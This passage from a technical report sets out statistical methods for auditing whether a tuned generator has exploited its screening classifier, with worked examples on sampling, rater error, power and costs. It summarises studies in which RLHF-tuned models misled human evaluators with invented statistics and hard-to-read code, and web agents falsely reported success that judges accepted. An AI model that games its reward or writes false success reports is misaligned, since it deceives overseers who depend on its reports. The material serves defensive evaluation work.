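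In the earlier ensemble example, 60% of the 2,000 accepted episodes with high disagreement were bad, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. Suppose raters label 200 episodes from each stratum and find the same percentages.

| Stratum | Episodes | Labelled | Weight | Bad ones found | Estimated bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Low disagreement | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
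| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 140 | 2,000 |

The weighted bad share is correctly 20%. Without weights, it would be 35% (140 of 400). A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the share almost as precisely, but it would contain only about 80 bad episodes. The extra 60 bad episodes help identify what the classifier's blind spots have in common.

If the operator labelled only the high-disagreement episodes, the audit would give a bad share of 60%, three times the true share. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody has looked at the other 8,000 episodes. The comparison with the baseline is also biased if raters see only the tuned generator's suspicious episodes but a random sample of the baseline's, because they will find a rise in the bad share even when nothing has changed.

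OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of suspicious items. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. The audit covered only 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so from the audit alone, the overall share could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. The true share is probably much closer to 16.4%, since o3 solved the other problems consistently. OpenAI states which problems it audited, but quoting 59.4% as the error rate of the whole benchmark would almost certainly overstate it.

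The operator can also stratify by classifier score. The highest-scoring episodes need plenty of labels even though they look safest, because episodes in a classifier's blind spot also score well. Stratifying by generator version shows when the share of bad episodes began to rise. If the training set contains 7,000 episodes from an early copy of the generator and 3,000 from a later one, the operator compares the two versions' bad shares directly, but weights them 70 to 30 to get the share for the whole set.

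### Correcting for rater error

Raters miss some bad episodes and flag some good ones. Let s be the share of bad episodes that they catch, f the share of good episodes that they wrongly flag, and π the true bad share. The share that they report is then

r = s × π + f × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

π = (r − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that act as judges.

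Suppose raters catch 80% of bad episodes, wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and flag 10% of all episodes. The true share of bad episodes is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%, so nearly half of the flagged episodes are good. False flags matter most when bad episodes are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out for content moderation. If only 1% of episodes were bad, the same raters would flag 5.75%.

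To estimate s and f, the operator needs episodes whose quality is known for certain, for example because experts have examined them without a time limit. The estimates are still uncertain. If f is estimated from 5 false flags among 100 good episodes, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, and the corrected bad share could be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

The rise in the bad share is much less sensitive to this uncertainty. If raters make errors at the same rates on both generators, the false flags mostly cancel, and

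reported rise = (s − f) × true rise.

In the earlier blind-spot example, the true bad share rose from 6.6% to 36.7%. These raters would report about 10% and 32.5%, a rise of 22.5 points, and the correction brings that back to 30. Across the interval for f, the corrected rise varies only from about 29 to 33 points. An audit can therefore measure exploitation quite well even if its raters measure the baseline's bad share poorly.

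METR adjusted its result by dividing the share of AI fixes that the maintainers accepted by 68%, the share of human fixes that they accepted. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with f = 32% and s = 100%, so it assumes that the maintainers caught every bad fix. If they missed some, the true share of bad fixes is higher than METR's estimate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include the uncertainty in the result. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. On the 164 pairs used to measure its error rates, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and the two error rates at random each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. For episodes, the operator would redraw starting states instead of papers.

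The formula fails when the reported share is below f, because it then gives a negative share, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for a film catalogue depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge that recognised about a fifth of the known problem patterns in customer transactions flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover a bad share from zero flags. The formula is also unreliable when the raters' s and f are close together. If they catch 30% of bad episodes and flag 20% of good ones, the correction multiplies every sampling error by ten.

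When the sample is stratified, the raters' error rates need weights too. Suppose raters catch 90% of the bad high-disagreement episodes in the table above but only 50% of the bad low-disagreement ones. They catch 84% of the bad episodes among the 400 labelled, but the weighted rate is 74%. Correcting the bad share with the unweighted rate would give too low an estimate.

### When tuned samples are harder to judge

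The correction assumes that raters judge the tuned generator's episodes as accurately as they judged the episodes used to estimate s and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this judge invariance and notes that reusing error rates for a different model depends on it. Tuning is likely to violate this assumption because a screening classifier usually learns from human labels, so it tends to accept the kinds of bad episode that people overlooked. If the generator learns to produce those kinds, the raters will miss them too.

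Suppose the raters caught 80% of bad episodes in the earlier test, but the tuned generator's bad episodes are subtler. The true bad share is 36.7% in every row.

| Tuned generator's bad episodes that raters catch | Share reported | Share after correction with the old 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 7.3% |

In the last row, the corrected share is barely above the baseline's 6.6%, so the operator would wrongly conclude that the generator had not exploited the classifier. More labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

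To avoid this, the operator has to measure the raters' errors again on the tuned generator's accepted episodes. Experts with more time, or a simulator that replays the actions, should examine a random subset of those episodes, including ones that the raters passed. Rechecking only the flagged episodes finds false flags but not misses. (The next section covers how to combine a few careful labels with many less reliable ones.)

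### Evidence that tuning can fool people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model against a reward model that imitates human judgements. The researchers tuned models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. For the questions, they used either a reward model built for that task or a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

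For each task, people then judged the tuned and untuned models' output on the same 250 questions or problems, without knowing which model had produced it. The 35 evaluators for the question task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes per program. The gold standard was the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before tuning | After tuning |
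|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the problems that both models got wrong, so the rise does not come from a change in which problems the tuned model failed. Overall, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after tuning, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the rise either.

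Evaluators found the tuned models' invented statistics and quotations more convincing, and their arguments for wrong answers more consistent. The tuned models' programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs sometimes passed all of these tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untuned model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

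Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tuned models on true correctness. People's acceptance of wrong outputs then rose much less, so most of the effect came from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. An audit that corrected for rater error using rates measured on the untuned models' outputs would have recovered only 56% to 74% of the true share of bad outputs, even if evaluators had never flagged a correct one.

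Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code for the question task cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to make its answers sound right.

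Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they put the cut passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cut passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two settings. They would be somewhat surprised if the similar flaws in the programming task explained most of the effect there.

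*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They argue that many developers cut long inputs, and that they withheld the passage because real judges do not have time to check long texts.

The critique is a strong reason not to treat rises of 18 to 24 points as typical of RLHF. But people did accept more wrong output from these models, and the critics' retraining doesn't change that. The conditions the critics object to are also common in screening. A classifier that is given eight frames of a video, like the reward models in the question task, lacks information it needs to score the sample. The programming result is probably the best guide for an operator, because the criticism weakens it less.

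Tuning can make bad output less subtle. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to make language models more persuasive, then collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training. The later claims were more obviously false, but the model got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. Although the judges were copies of the model and not people, the result is still a good reason not to use a model related to the tuned generator as a rater.

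Raters can also do badly before any tuning. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged language models' answers to digital-circuit problems. On seven questions for which no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgements marked a wrong answer as correct. If raters start at that level, the operator needs better raters or a different gold standard before considering how tuning affects their accuracy.

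### Audits of agents and generated environments

Lù and colleagues ran the largest of these audits of agent experience. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from 1,302 attempts by four language models at 351 tasks on websites, and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 automatic judges built on language models.

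At least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' official checking rules had a lower bad share, 16%, but they also rejected 44% of the successful attempts. For the most precise language-model judge, the bad share ranged from about 5% on simple office tasks to 37% on tasks that depended on images. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore be mistaken for exploitation.

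The judges often treated the agent's own account as true. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the attempt. Another put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge recorded a purchase. An agent tuned against such a judge could easily earn reward by writing confident false reports. The same reports could also mislead human raters, so an audit should have them check the final state of the website before reading the report.

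The bad share also varies between agents that nobody has tuned against the judge. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the same judge had a bad share of 18% on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82% precision) and 58% on attempts by o3 (42% precision). But the judge agreed with the reference labels more often for o3 (89% against 86%). The figures imply that o3 succeeded in about 9% of its attempts, so the judge could be right most of the time just by rejecting attempts.

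Audits of generated tasks and environments have mostly found smaller shares of bad samples. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 synthetic programming tasks that had passed automatic verification. The reference solution was wrong in 12.7% of them, and 10% of the tasks were not well defined. The automatically chosen test results were also wrong for 12.7%, nearly all because the pipeline produced tests with empty expected results when a task asked for a function without specifying input and output. The developers removed this blind spot with a simple rule after people found it.

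*QUEST* (2026) audited synthetic research tasks from its final, filtered training set. The raters first aligned their standards on a shared set of examples. Among 100 open-ended tasks, they found eight faults, such as missing criteria or a repetitive report, so at most 8% of these tasks were faulty. The tasks with objectively checkable answers took more than an hour each to inspect, because some came with over 2,000 lines of checking code.

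*LogicEnvGen* (2026) had people judge 110 simulated environments for household-style robot tasks, 90 that the automatic checker had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. They agreed with all 20 rejections and called one accepted environment invalid. With one invalid environment found in 90, the true share of invalid environments among those accepted could still be as high as about 6%. The raters applied the same criteria as the checker, so the audit tests whether the checker applies its rules correctly. It would miss an environment that follows every rule but is useless for training.

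| Study | What people labelled | Number labelled | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Web-agent attempts | 1,302, accepted and rejected | 30% of those accepted by the most precise language-model judge |
| *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* | AI-written fixes that passed tests | 265 | About half, after adjustment |
| *X-Coder* | Programming tasks | 150 | 12.7% with a wrong reference solution |
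| *QUEST* | Open-ended research tasks | 100 | At most 8% |
| *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* | Computer-use tasks | 144 | 5.6% |
| *LogicEnvGen* | Simulated environments that passed the checker | 90 | 1.1% |

None of these audits covers video from a world model, and none compares a generator before and after someone tuned it to pass the screen. The audit of 144 computer-use tasks came close to allowing such a comparison because it sampled three successive rounds of training, but its 5.6% figure for invalid tasks pools all three. Reporting the same labels separately for the first and last rounds could have shown whether the share of invalid tasks was rising, although with about 48 tasks per round, only a large rise would have been distinguishable from chance.

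## Cost and statistical power of each measurement

The audit procedure described earlier labels 200 accepted episodes from each generator. That is more than enough to detect a rise in bad share from 6.6% to 36.7%, but it will miss a rise from 6.6% to 10% about three times in four. A measurement's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects a real rise of a given size. An operator can calculate it before paying for any labels.

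### How many labels an audit needs

Let p₁ be the baseline generator's bad share and p₂ the tuned generator's. The number of randomly chosen accepted episodes that people must label from each generator is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version of the formula for comparing two language models.

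| Baseline's bad share | Tuned generator's bad share | Labels per generator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 36.7% | 26 |
| 6.6% | 15% | 210 |
| 6.6% | 10% | 1,030 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The size of the rise matters most because it is squared, so detecting half the rise takes roughly four times as many labels.

The first figure is too low. Only one or two of 26 baseline episodes would be bad, and the formula uses a normal approximation that is poor for such small counts. A variant in *Statistical primer*, which pools the two shares in part of the calculation, gives 29, and a standard correction for small counts gives about 35. Forty labels per generator would be a sensible minimum.

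The conventional choice of 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate treats false alarms as worse than misses, as Gan (2025) notes in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. An operator might well consider misses worse, since a false alarm leads to some extra labelling and a miss puts bad episodes into the training set. Detecting the rise from 6.6% to 10% with 95% power takes about 1,700 labels per generator.

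These figures also assume that raters make no mistakes. If they catch 80% of bad episodes and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, as in the earlier example, a true rise of 3.4 points appears as a rise of about 2.6. The number of labels needed per generator then rises from 1,030 to about 2,400, so better raters can be worth a much higher wage.

The operator can collect fewer labels by reusing the baseline's. With 5,000 baseline labels already collected, each new copy of the tuned generator needs about 670 labels instead of 1,030. Reuse is valid only if the raters, the definition of a bad episode and the threshold stay the same.

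A small audit that finds no significant rise in bad episodes doesn't show that there was none. Suppose raters find 14 bad episodes among 200 from the baseline and 16 among 200 from the tuned generator. The measured rise is one percentage point, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 6. The operator should report that interval. Gan advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed result, because it adds almost nothing to the p-value.

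If raters find no bad episodes in n independent labels, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound: the bad share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. No bad episodes in 300 labels therefore bounds the share at 1%, because a generator with a bad share of exactly 1% would produce a clean sample of that size only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But a generator with a bad share of 0.5% would produce a clean sample only 22% of the time, so an operator who wants to show that the share is below 1% should plan for more than 300 labels and for finding a few bad episodes.

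### Episodes from the same world

The formula assumes that each label provides independent information. Episodes from the same generated world often share defects, for example because the world has a table that objects can fall through. If the operator labels m episodes from each world and the correlation between episodes in the same world is r, the required number of labels is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

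With 20 episodes per world and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8. The audit for the rise from 6.6% to 10% then needs about 4,940 labels per generator, from about 250 worlds.

A correlation of 0.2 is not especially high. Miller measured the effect of correlated questions on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated as if all 2,500 questions were independent, which implies a correlation of almost 0.3 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Required sample sizes grow with the square of that ratio, so the DROP questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

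Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An operator who used such a standard error to plan an audit would collect only 16 to 36% of the labels needed.

The simplest remedy is to label one episode per world. That can waste time if raters need a while to understand each world before they can judge anything in it. The cheapest number of episodes per world is then

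√[(cost of learning a world / cost of judging an episode) × (1 − r) / r].

If learning a world takes as long as judging one episode, and labels from the same world have a correlation of 0.2, judging two episodes per world gives the most precise estimate for the time spent. When a world has several labels, the operator should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole worlds, not single episodes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that does this and also calculates power.

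Similarity between episodes can also reduce the number of labels needed. If both generators start from the same states, both will tend to produce bad episodes from the hard ones, and the operator can compare the two labels within each state. With a correlation of 0.3 between paired labels, about 730 pairs are enough to detect the rise from 6.6% to 10%, compared with 1,030 labels from each generator without pairing. Miller recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions. In screening, though, some states will yield an accepted episode from only one generator. Dropping those states would change what is being measured, because a tuned generator may have learned to pass in exactly the states where the baseline failed.

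### Repeated checks during tuning

Suppose an operator tests for a rise after every 100 labels and stops as soon as the result is significant. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate, but over ten tests the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls this peeking a well-known form of p-hacking, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

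A *confidence sequence* lets the operator check the results after each label and stop at any time without raising the error rate, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. This works because the sequence has one interval for each sample size, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value.

To use one here, the operator labels episodes in pairs, one from each generator. A pair counts as 1 if only the tuned generator's episode is bad, −1 if only the baseline's is bad, and 0 otherwise. After t pairs, a common version of the interval is

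average ± σ × √[2(tc + 1)/(t²c) × log(√(tc + 1)/0.05)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the pair values and c is a constant fixed in advance. The choice of c determines the sample size at which the interval compares best with an ordinary one, which is about t = 8.2/c. Even there, the half-width is 3.04σ/√t, compared with 1.96σ/√t for the ordinary interval.

Because of this extra width, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10% with 80% power can take up to about 2,000 pairs, almost twice as many as a single planned test needs. But a large rise ends the audit early. With c set for 2,000 pairs, the audit would typically detect a rise to 36.7% after about 80 pairs. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few labels. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops versions valid at every sample size.

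Checking successive copies of a generator is a different problem because each copy has its own bad share. If the operator compares ten copies with the baseline, a simple way to limit false positives is to test each at the 0.5% level instead of 5%, which raises the number of labels needed per generator from 1,030 to about 1,750. The correction can matter even with very large samples. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine language models, each scored on 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant.

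### Bias that more samples do not remove

A held-out classifier or an ensemble can check every accepted episode, so sampling error is hardly a concern. But both methods rely on classifiers' verdicts, and checking more episodes doesn't bring those verdicts closer to the truth.

The earlier classifier catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, so it flags 10.6% of the baseline's accepted episodes, where the true bad share is 6.6%. If tuning raises that share to 10%, but the new bad episodes are subtler and the classifier catches only 60% of the tuned generator's bad episodes, it flags 10.5%. The flagged rate doesn't show the increase, and checking more episodes would only make the operator more confident that there was none.

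Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of cases can still misestimate the share of cases with a given label by up to five points. The errors can go in opposite directions for two models, so a comparison between them can be off by up to ten points. To be sure of detecting a 3.4-point rise from verdicts alone, the operator would need a classifier that agrees with the truth on more than 98.3% of episodes from each generator.

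### Combining verdicts with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a model's many verdicts with a few human labels. The operator runs the held-out classifier on all accepted episodes and has people label a random subset. The estimate is

average verdict on all episodes + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled ones,

where 1 means bad and 0 means good.

Suppose the classifier flags 10.5% of 10,000 accepted episodes. People label 500 of them and call 52 bad (10.4%), while the classifier flags 55 of the same 500 (11%). The estimated share of bad episodes is 10.5% + (10.4% − 11%), or 9.9%. This is lower than the 10.4% from the labels alone because the labelled subset has a higher share of flagged episodes than the full set, and so probably a higher share of bad ones.

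The second term removes the classifier's bias on average, however large the bias is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several real datasets. In every one, intervals calculated from uncorrected predictions failed to contain the true value.

The operator can also multiply the verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ never makes it less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. The choice of λ matters a lot when bad episodes are rare. For the classifier above on the baseline's episodes, each label counts as 1.2 labels with λ = 1 and as 1.9 with the best weight, about 0.55.

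With the best weight and far more verdicts than labels, each label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. A correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the effective number of labels. For the classifier that catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the correlation is 0.69 on the baseline's episodes and would be 0.75 on the tuned generator's if its error rates stayed the same. Detecting the rise from 6.6% to 10% then takes about 550 labels per generator instead of 1,030, plus verdicts on 10,000 episodes from each.

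The method is also safer than a held-out classifier used alone, because a weaker classifier widens the interval without biasing it. If the classifier catches only half of the tuned generator's bad episodes, its correlation with the human labels falls to 0.46 and each label counts as only 1.3 labels. However, the method corrects only toward the human labels, so it can't help with defects that the raters also miss.

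### A limit on what verdicts can save

Dorner and colleagues show that no statistical method can make a few dozen labels as informative as thousands when the judgements are yes-or-no and the labelled cases are a simple random sample. They prove that no unbiased method can do better in this setting than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. If the judge is also no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge's verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels.

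For screening, the judged model's accuracy is the share of accepted episodes that are good, which makes the condition easy to meet. If 99% of accepted episodes are good, the limit applies to any classifier that agrees with people on 99% of them or fewer. A more accurate classifier, which makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the generator, has a higher ceiling of 2/ε. In the example, 6.6% of the baseline's accepted episodes are bad and the classifier is wrong on 5.3% of all accepted episodes, so its ceiling is about 2.5, and it achieves 1.9.

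Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, it was always below two. Using the judge's probability instead of its yes-or-no answer increased the saving a little, and raised it slightly above two for one more model.

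A classifier can agree with people on most episodes without reducing the number of human labels needed. One that flagged 6.6% of the baseline's episodes at random would agree with people on 88% of them and have no overall bias, but its verdicts would save no labels. The operator should therefore measure the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and human labels on episodes from the generator under test.

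The limit does not cover tasks where judging is much easier than producing. For instance, checking in a simulator that no object passed through a wall is easier than generating a video in which none does. The limit also does not rule out further savings from choosing which episodes to label, though Dorner and colleagues found that dividing cases into strata rarely brought savings above a factor of two for the strongest models.

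### How many episodes to label, and which ones

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a fixed budget between a weak rater, such as a classifier, and a strong one, such as a person. Let V be the variance of the human labels and E the average squared difference between label and verdict. If every episode gets a verdict, the best share to label is

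√[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × E / (V − E)].

If the operator calibrates the verdicts so that each is the probability that the episode is bad, E/(V − E) equals (1 − ρ²)/ρ². If the correlation ρ is 0.7, a verdict costs 1 cent and a label costs $2, people should label about 7% of the episodes. In the example of the rise from 6.6% to 10%, that means about 560 labels and 7,800 verdicts per generator.

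When E is close to V or larger, the rule is to have people label everything. If bad episodes are rare, even a small rate of disagreement with people can bring uncalibrated verdicts to this point. With a bad share of 6.6%, V is 0.062, so a yes-or-no classifier that disagrees with people on 7% of episodes makes this estimator less precise than human labels alone. Calibration can often make such a classifier useful.

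A second rule, active labelling, favours episodes on which the classifier is uncertain. The chance of labelling an episode should be proportional to the typical size of the classifier's error on it, up to a maximum of 1. For a calibrated probability g, that size is √[g(1 − g)], so an episode with a 50% chance of being bad is about 3.6 times as likely to be labelled as one with a 2% chance. Weighting each human correction by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased.

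Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between two chatbots. Active labelling reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget the strong rater alone would have needed. The strong rater in this test was a majority vote of ten verdicts from a language model. In another test, with human labels for question answering, both rules improved on human labels alone, but active labelling did little better than labelling a fixed share. An idealized version given the classifier's true errors often did much better, so the main obstacle is poor estimates of when the classifier is wrong.

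Active labelling is particularly risky for measuring exploitation, because the classifier will be confident about episodes in its blind spot and so they will rarely be chosen. Suppose the rule labels 20% of the episodes that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being bad. It then labels only 1.3% of those with a 0.1% chance, and each bad episode that raters find among them counts as about 80 in the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but it can vary widely from one audit to the next. Labelling a fixed share at random is safer, or the operator can set a minimum, such as labelling at least 5% of every kind of episode.

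Both rules depend on quantities that the operator doesn't know at first. Angelopoulos and colleagues either took them from earlier comparisons of other models or estimated them by labelling the first 200 examples in full. The operator can use the baseline's labels to estimate them for a tuned generator. If tuning has changed the classifier's error rates, the division of the budget will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

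### Prices

The price of a label depends mostly on how long a rater needs. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study of misleading answers, evaluators had three minutes for each answer and spent about nine on each program. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a label would cost $1.50 for an answer and about $4.65 for a program. Inspecting one of *QUEST*'s tasks with a checkable answer took more than an hour, so that label would cost more than $30. If a robot episode takes four minutes, it costs $2, and an audit of two generators with 1,030 labels each costs $4,120 and takes 137 hours.

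Model verdicts are much cheaper. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) put the cost of a perfect top-items ranking from a frontier model at about 42 cents in total. It also found that correcting a small judge's bias was better value than paying for the frontier judge, except for the last few points of accuracy. For a small classifier, 1 cent per verdict is a reasonable assumption, though long videos may cost more.

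Training another classifier might cost $50 in computing if the operator adapts an existing model. At that price, training four extra members for an ordinary ensemble costs $200. Collecting 2,000 new labels for training data would cost $4,000, about as much as the audit itself. The test that trains classifiers to disagree needs only 20 unlabelled episodes from the tuned generator, but its 100 baseline repetitions can require 500 training runs, which would cost $25,000. The operator can reuse the baseline results, so testing each later copy of the generator costs at most $250.

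Most of the cost of a gold-model comparison comes from generating and screening candidates. The earlier procedure used 1,000 episodes for each of 200 starting states. Screening all 200,000 at 1 cent each costs $2,000, not counting the cost of generating them. Gold-model verdicts on the top 50 episodes per state, at 4 cents each, add $400. The starting states are the independent units. If the proxy-gold gap varies between states with a standard deviation of 30 points, 200 states give a standard error of about 2 points, and generating more episodes per state won't reduce it much.

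When the results of training are the gold standard, the sample size is the number of training runs. To detect a difference δ between two average success rates that vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the operator needs about

2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ²

runs per training set. Testing a robot on 200 trials gives a standard error of about 3 points by itself, so σ will rarely be smaller than that. With σ at 3 points, detecting a 3-point drop takes 16 runs per set, or 17 after a correction for the small sample.

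A rise in bad share from 6.6% to 10% would probably cause a much smaller drop. Suppose a training set with 40% bad episodes lowers success by 10 points and the harm is proportional to the bad share. A 3.4-point rise then lowers success by 0.85 points, and detecting that drop takes nearly 200 runs per set. At an assumed $200 per run, testing both generators would cost about $78,000. Training results are therefore a poor way to detect a small rise, though they may be the only way to find out whether a large one matters.

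### The methods compared

The sample sizes in this table are for the rise from 6.6% to 10%, except where it gives another target.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | A rise in the bad share and its size | Defects that raters overlook | Labels | 1,030 labels per generator |
| Held-out classifier | More episodes that a second classifier rejects | Shared blind spots | Finding or training an independent classifier | 2,000 unlabelled episodes per generator, if its error rates hold |
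| Ensemble disagreement | Output that the classifiers' training data did not cover | Errors common to all members | Training the members | About 200 labels to check that the signal predicts bad episodes |
| Gold-model comparison | Growth of the proxy-gold gap with pressure | Errors shared with the gold model | Generating and screening candidates | 200 starting states for a standard error of about 2 points |
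| Results of training | Harm to the trained agent | Small rises, and defects that don't affect the test tasks | Training runs | 17 runs per set for a 3-point drop in success |
| Audit combined with a held-out classifier | A rise in the bad share and its size | Defects that raters overlook | Labels | 550 labels and 10,000 verdicts per generator |

### Dividing a budget of $4,000

Suppose an operator has $4,000 to find out whether tuning has raised the bad share from 6.6% to 10%. The full $4,000 would buy 1,000 labels per generator and give 79% power, but leave nothing for checking the raters. Prediction-powered inference gives about the same power for $2,490, so the operator can spend the rest on checking them. The plan assumes that the operator has already generated 10,000 accepted episodes with each generator, with every episode in a different world.

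| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out classifier, adapted from a different pretrained model | 1 | $50 |
| Its verdicts on accepted episodes | 10,000 per generator | $200 |
| Human labels on a random subset | 560 per generator | $2,240 |
| Second labels on a fifth of that subset | 112 per generator | $448 |
| Labels on rejected episodes | 30 per generator | $120 |
| Expert rechecks of tuned episodes that raters passed | 50 at $10 each | $500 |
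| Reserve for more labels | 221 labels | $442 |
| Total | | $4,000 |

The reserve is there in case the correlation between verdicts and labels turns out to be lower than 0.7. Using all of it brings the audit to about 670 labels per generator, which keeps the power at 80% for correlations down to about 0.61. The operator should decide whether to use it by looking only at the correlation, before comparing the generators' bad shares, because a decision influenced by those shares would be another form of peeking.

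None of the budget goes to training runs, because all of it would pay for only ten runs per generator. That is enough to detect a drop in success of about 4 points, but the expected drop is less than one. None goes to ensemble disagreement either, because four more classifiers and their verdicts on all 20,000 episodes would cost $1,000 without estimating the bad share. An operator who expected a rise to 36.7% could spend most of the budget on finding out what the bad episodes have in common, because 40 labels per generator would cost only $160.

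The expert rechecks are the weakest part of the plan. If 10% of the episodes that raters passed were bad, 50 rechecks would almost certainly find at least one. If 5% were bad, there would be an 8% chance of finding none, even though 5% is larger than the rise the operator is looking for. Bounding the share of bad episodes at 1% would take 300 rechecks that found none, and would cost $3,000.

The calculation also assumes accurate raters. If raters catch 80% of bad episodes and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, the smallest rise the same plan could detect with 80% power is, at best, a rise to about 12%. To detect a rise to 10%, the operator would need either more than twice as many labels or more accurate raters. Giving raters a clearer definition of a bad episode and better training may well cost less than the extra labels.
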